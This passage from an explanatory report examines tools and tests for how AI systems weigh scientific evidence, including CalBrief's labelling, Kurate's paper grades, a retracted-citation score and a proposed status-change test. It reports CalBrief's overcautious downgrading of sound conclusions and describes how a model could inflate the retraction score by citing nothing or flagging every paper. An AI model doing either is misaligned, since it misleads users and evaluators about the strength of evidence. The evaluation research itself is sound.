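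Nearly all the errors were in the cautious direction. Of the 61 moderate conclusions, CalBrief called 22 weak, 16 uncertain and 21 insufficiently supported. Its rules lowered the label when a collection lacked evidence from outside the original setting, even if the conclusion made no claim beyond that setting. Under such rules, "blood pressure fell by 2.5 mmHg more than with placebo in this trial" would get a lower label because nobody had tested the extract in children. Like the warnings about bad statistics, the rules cast doubt on sound claims as well as weak ones.

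Fu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the same conclusions directly, to find out which part of the system caused the problem. They used a score from 0 to 1 that weights the moderate and weak labels equally.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct question, two labels | 0.530 |
| Direct question, four labels | 0.223 |
| Four labels plus information on gaps | 0.219 |
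| Full CalBrief system | 0.041 |

Fu and colleagues attribute 63% of the total drop to the extra labels, 1% to the information on gaps and 36% to the rest of the system. But the human labels were only ever "moderate" or "weak", so "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" were always marked wrong. Much of the 63% therefore comes from the scoring. When they counted those two answers as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.647, above the 0.555 it got with two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash didn't gain in this way.

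The benchmark is small, and two people independently labelled the strength of only 12 conclusions. It still gives a good reason to include claims that deserve confidence, as well as weak ones, when testing any rule for discounting evidence.

### Quality judgements with their sources

Kurate, a system that Vowels and Cummins (2026) describe in *Kurate*, grades individual papers and links each judgement to the passage behind it. They applied it to 4,347 medical papers, 3,913 of which report randomised trials. It compares a paper with its registration and protocol where these are available, and scores eight things:

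- statistical power
- whether the design can show cause and effect
- preregistration
- selective reporting
- validity of the measurements
- whether the authors planned the analysis in advance
- transparency of the report
- funding and conflicts of interest

For SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, Kurate found that the researchers had registered the trial eleven days before it began and had reported the main outcome they registered. It gave the paper an A. A reader who doubts the grade can check the passages.

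Across all the papers, Kurate marked 225 for inclusion as evidence, 1,835 for use with caveats or a manual check, and 2,287 for exclusion. It excluded 72 of the 280 papers graded A, because certain serious problems rule a paper out whatever its grade.

Vowels and Cummins checked the information that Kurate extracts, but not the grades it assigns. On documents not used in its development, Kurate's output matched expert labels for 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. It got only 19 of 30 confidence intervals right. Kurate also doesn't check whether numbers are consistent with each other, so it could miss the impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

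No comparable set of expert grades exists yet, as Vowels and Cummins point out. Even expert agreement wouldn't show that the grades predict which findings hold up. The share of papers graded A to C rises from 4.3% before 2000 to 71.0% since 2020. This may partly reflect better research, but older trials also have fewer registrations and protocols online, so a low grade can reflect missing documents rather than a bad trial.

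### Chauhan's score for retracted citations

Chauhan proposes a score for one kind of status, retraction:

*R*<sub>a</sub> = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all citations that support a claim).

If an answer has 20 supporting citations and gives no warning that one of the cited papers was retracted, the score is 0.95. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. Software could calculate most of this from existing retraction records, but someone would still have to judge whether each citation supports a claim and whether any warning is adequate.

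The score hardly varies on ordinary questions. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often get about 0.998, because retractions are rare. The score is more useful on topics with many retractions. When Yao and colleagues asked about retracted stem cell papers, ChatGPT-4o used 74 of them and flagged 46 or 47. If each answer had one supporting citation, the model's average score would be about 0.63.

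A model can also raise its score without handling retractions any better. An answer that repeats a retracted finding and cites nothing gets the maximum score of 1. An answer with one unflagged retracted paper among 5 supporting citations gets 0.80, and one with the same paper among 50 gets 0.98, although both repeat the same bad finding. A model that attached a retraction warning to every paper would also get 1. Testers should therefore also report how many retracted findings appear without a citation and how often the model wrongly warns about sound papers.

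The score doesn't cover confidence either. A model could mention a retraction and still give the finding a 95% chance of being true.

### A test that changes only status

None of these tests shows whether a model changes its confidence by the right amount when a paper's status changes. A suitable test would have five steps:

1. Collect several hundred claims for which later evidence exists or is on its way, and note the true status of each paper.
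2. Prepare versions of each paper that make the same claim. Some differ only in a label: none, "preprint, not peer reviewed", "peer-reviewed journal article" or "retracted". Others differ in completeness, with the abstract alone or the full text.
3. Show each version to the model in a new chat and ask for the probability of a precisely defined outcome. Repeat the question several times and average the answers, so that random variation doesn't look like a reaction.
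4. Record the change in log-odds between versions.
5. Score the answers to the versions with true labels against the outcomes.

The change in step 4 is

ln[*p*<sub>label</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>label</sub>)] − ln[*p*<sub>none</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>none</sub>)].

Percentage points would be misleading here, because a fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 59% to 39% both cut the odds by a factor of a little over 2, and so imply similar doubts about the source. In the earlier example with the abstract alone, 59% and 39% were the right answers for a reviewed and an unreviewed trial, respectively.

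Steps 4 and 5 need different labels. Step 4 can use false labels, because changing only the label shows how strongly the model reacts to it. But relabelling a journal article as a preprint doesn't make its claim any less likely to replicate, so scoring those answers against the outcomes would reward models that ignore labels. For step 5, testers should compare the model's Brier score with true labels to its score with no labels. A model that uses status well should score better with the labels.

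The test also needs changes that shouldn't affect the model's answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses paraphrases, reordered text and irrelevant additions as changes that shouldn't matter, and omissions and contradictions as changes that should. If adding a file number changes the answer as much as adding "not peer reviewed" does, the model isn't responding specifically to peer-review status. The study also reserves 100 of its 520 scenarios for a final test, which prevents researchers from choosing the prompt that happens to work best on those scenarios.

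When a model sees a paper's full text instead of only the abstract, its confidence should rise if the analysis included every participant and fall if it left out 19 dropouts. An average change of zero could therefore come from a model that ignores the methods or from one that reads them well, and only scoring against outcomes can distinguish the two. Most labels should also matter less once the model has the full text, as they should for the reader of the plant extract trial.

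A model should also have to predict replication better than a simple forecast based on the original p-value. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, found that such forecasts were more accurate than prediction markets. They also show that if journals selected papers only by p-value, publication would tell a reader who already knows the p-value nothing more about the finding. Knowing that a journal published the paper can help such a reader only if referees also catch other problems, such as missing participants.

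### What should count as true

Replication is the most direct outcome to use in such a test, but a claim's chance of replicating differs from its chance of being true. Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a replication has a 70% chance of detecting a true effect and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the same direction. The chance of a successful replication is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 56.5%. A model that correctly gave the claim an 80% chance of being true would look overconfident by more than 20 points if scored on replication. The question should therefore specify the exact event, such as "a new study with 1,000 participants finds a significant effect in the same direction".

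How informative a replication is depends heavily on its size. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size. Given the original finding alone, they put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication of that size lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. Larger replications are more informative but still often inconclusive, as van Aert and colleagues found for SCORE.

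SCORE is large enough to begin testing completeness, since researchers can show a model any of its 274 claims with the abstract or the full paper. But those claims all come from journals, and the pandemic project added at most 35 replications of preprints, far short of the roughly 310 claims in the earlier example. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates across the social sciences, which makes it reasonable to pool those fields but is little evidence about medicine. Models may also have learned the published results in training, so replications still under way would be safer to use. Researchers would have to wait for those results, because replications are slow and expensive, as *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) notes.

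Checking the original data is quicker, but it tests less. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises 67 teams' attempts to recalculate the results of 64 articles. The attempts fully succeeded 58.2% of the time from the original authors' final data and 28.4% from the raw data. An attempt may fail only because some files are missing, and the sample could still be biased even if the results are recalculated successfully.

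Independent reanalysis is somewhat more demanding. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which over 450 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses but came close to the original effect size in only 34%. The share of analysts who agree with a paper could serve as a graded outcome, though any faults in the data would affect all their analyses.

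Later corrections and retractions would cover far more papers, both preprints and journal articles. But they are a poor measure of truth, because most false findings are never corrected and journals look hardest at papers that attract attention. Retractions are also so rare that a model can get an excellent Brier score by predicting a near-zero chance of retraction for every paper. If the label in the test is "retracted", a later retraction can't be the outcome.

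Developers could test a model on preprints by having it predict whether the journal version keeps each claim. In the bioRxiv comparison, about 10% of main claims changed substantially, so a model that sees a preprint label should give the average claim roughly a 90% chance of surviving if a journal publishes it. This measures how well the model predicts revisions rather than whether it can tell which findings are true, but it offers more than 72,000 examples. That is close to the number of episodes used to train Ibis0, while there are only hundreds of replications. Developers could train on the revisions and keep the replications for testing, which would show whether learning to predict revisions also helps a model judge which findings are true.
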